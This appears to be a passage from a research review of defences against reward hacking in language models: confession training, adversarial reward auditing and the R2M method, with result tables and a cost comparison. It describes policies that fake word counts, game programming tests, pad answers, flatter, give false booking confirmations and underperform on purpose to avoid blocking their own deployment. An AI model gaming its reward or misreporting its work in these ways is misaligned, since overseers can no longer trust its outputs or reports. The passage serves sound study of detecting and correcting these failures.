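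Shopping is a favourable case because a table of product features is enough to show whether the customer chose well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. Participants who bought nothing also received no further information before the second rating, so they could not penalise an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do something similar when its false confirmations stopped earning rewards.

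### A separate reward for admitting faults

The model being trained may have information that the judge lacks. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to obtain it. After answering, the model is prompted to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more reward for the confession if it admits the cheating.

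OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of answers. That is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction, so if the model had broken an instruction in half of its answers, it would have left about 9% of the violations unreported.

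A more revealing experiment used a judge known to be bad at counting. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The policy learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the violations. The same model judged the confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the violations.

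*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the chances of success. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Trying to fool the judge then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but admitting the truth is easier, because the policy already has the evidence of what it did and the judge has to verify only one specific admission. Honesty earns more reward on average if the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. Similarly, if a confession stated that the hospital summary had left out the infection figures on page 31, the judge would have to check one page instead of forty.

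The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. They changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became more likely to report a definite failure and less likely to say it was unsure. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to check its answers more thoroughly. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the results seemed to get worse. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to avoid a high score, which would have prevented its deployment.

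OpenAI attributes most missed confessions to confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. A confession can't reveal a fault the model doesn't recognise. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer developers' questions honestly while leaving out problems they didn't think to ask about.

Confessions also don't stop the bad behaviour, since the answer keeps its reward. Subtracting points for every admitted fault would reward the model for hiding faults in the confession. Confessions are more useful for finding where the main reward is going wrong.

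### Training the judge on its own failures

Another approach is to look for the reward model's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two opponents while keeping the reward model fixed. A "Hacker" policy looks for answers that score highly without being good, and an "Auditor" tries to detect them from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker is also rewarded for getting past the Auditor, so both improve.

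The Auditor's examples of good answers are the ones people preferred in the original comparisons, checked against measures of quality for each task. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. The Auditor gives each answer a probability, A, of being genuine. When the real policy is trained, its reward is

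reward × A^γ,

where γ controls how severely suspicion counts. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps only 4%. Those were the Auditor's average probabilities for genuine answers and exploits that the reward model scored almost equally. The rule needs scores with a meaningful zero, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

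The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | With KL penalty | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
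| Programs that gamed the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model reduced exploitation a lot, but it also lowered helpfulness by about 9 points compared with the original reward. The Auditor reduced exploitation further with almost no loss of helpfulness. The held-out programming tests are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on an AI judge, but almost a fifth of the programs still gamed the visible tests.

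Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. But their Auditor is also fixed during the policy's training, and its verdict directly affects the reward. They expect it to keep working because it has already faced an opponent that was trying to evade it. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still find gaps.

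The Auditor was also less effective on unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padding fairly well, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, but neither transferred well to programming. Exploitation transferred more readily than detection. A Hacker rewarded only for gaming programming tests also became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

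Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model continuously instead. In their example, a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so the policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model an extra input, the policy's internal activity as it processes each answer. After every training step, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected answer, and uses them to adjust the small part of the reward model that produces the score.

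With GRPO and Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 29.5% to 35.6%, and the answers became shorter. On Reddit summaries, a smaller model's win rate rose from 75.2% to 81.0%. More surprisingly, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences in held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, even though no person had supplied any new labels.

But the apology case illustrates the problem without testing R2M, and it exposes a weakness in the method. If apologetic answers already score highest, R2M will label them as preferred and train the reward model to favour them more. The policy's internal activity would have to counteract this. Huang and colleagues found that this activity differs between exploitative and ordinary answers, but the reward model can't learn from that difference alone which kind is better.

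### Costs and remaining blind spots

The costs are hard to compare exactly because the experiments used different tasks and models. The hospital summary gives a common test of what each method could reveal:

| Method | Main extra cost | When it would expose the missing infection figures |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | True labels for about 3,250 examples, plus expert review of flagged answers | If the summary denied the infections outright |
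| Feedback after the outcome | A simulation, or a wait for real consequences | If the outcome shown to the judge included the infections |
| Confession | A second output to write and score | If the policy had read page 31 and recognised the omission as a fault |
| Adversarial auditing | Two more models to train; about 72 hours on eight GPUs in the experiment | If people had preferred summaries that reported such figures |
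| R2M | Very little computation | If the reward model's scores already favoured reporting them |

The lie detector is limited because Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it. An answer that leaves out the infections doesn't contradict those facts, and its reassuring clause about patient safety may be true.

Adversarial auditing and R2M rely on existing preferences or scores to define a good answer, so they are better at correcting padding and other features that the reward model wrongly rewards than faults that the original judges never noticed. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that deficiencies in the preference data may need other remedies. Feedback after the outcome can correct those deficiencies, but someone has to know which consequences to show the judge. For example, a simulation based only on the first ten pages of the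 hospital report would leave out the infections again.
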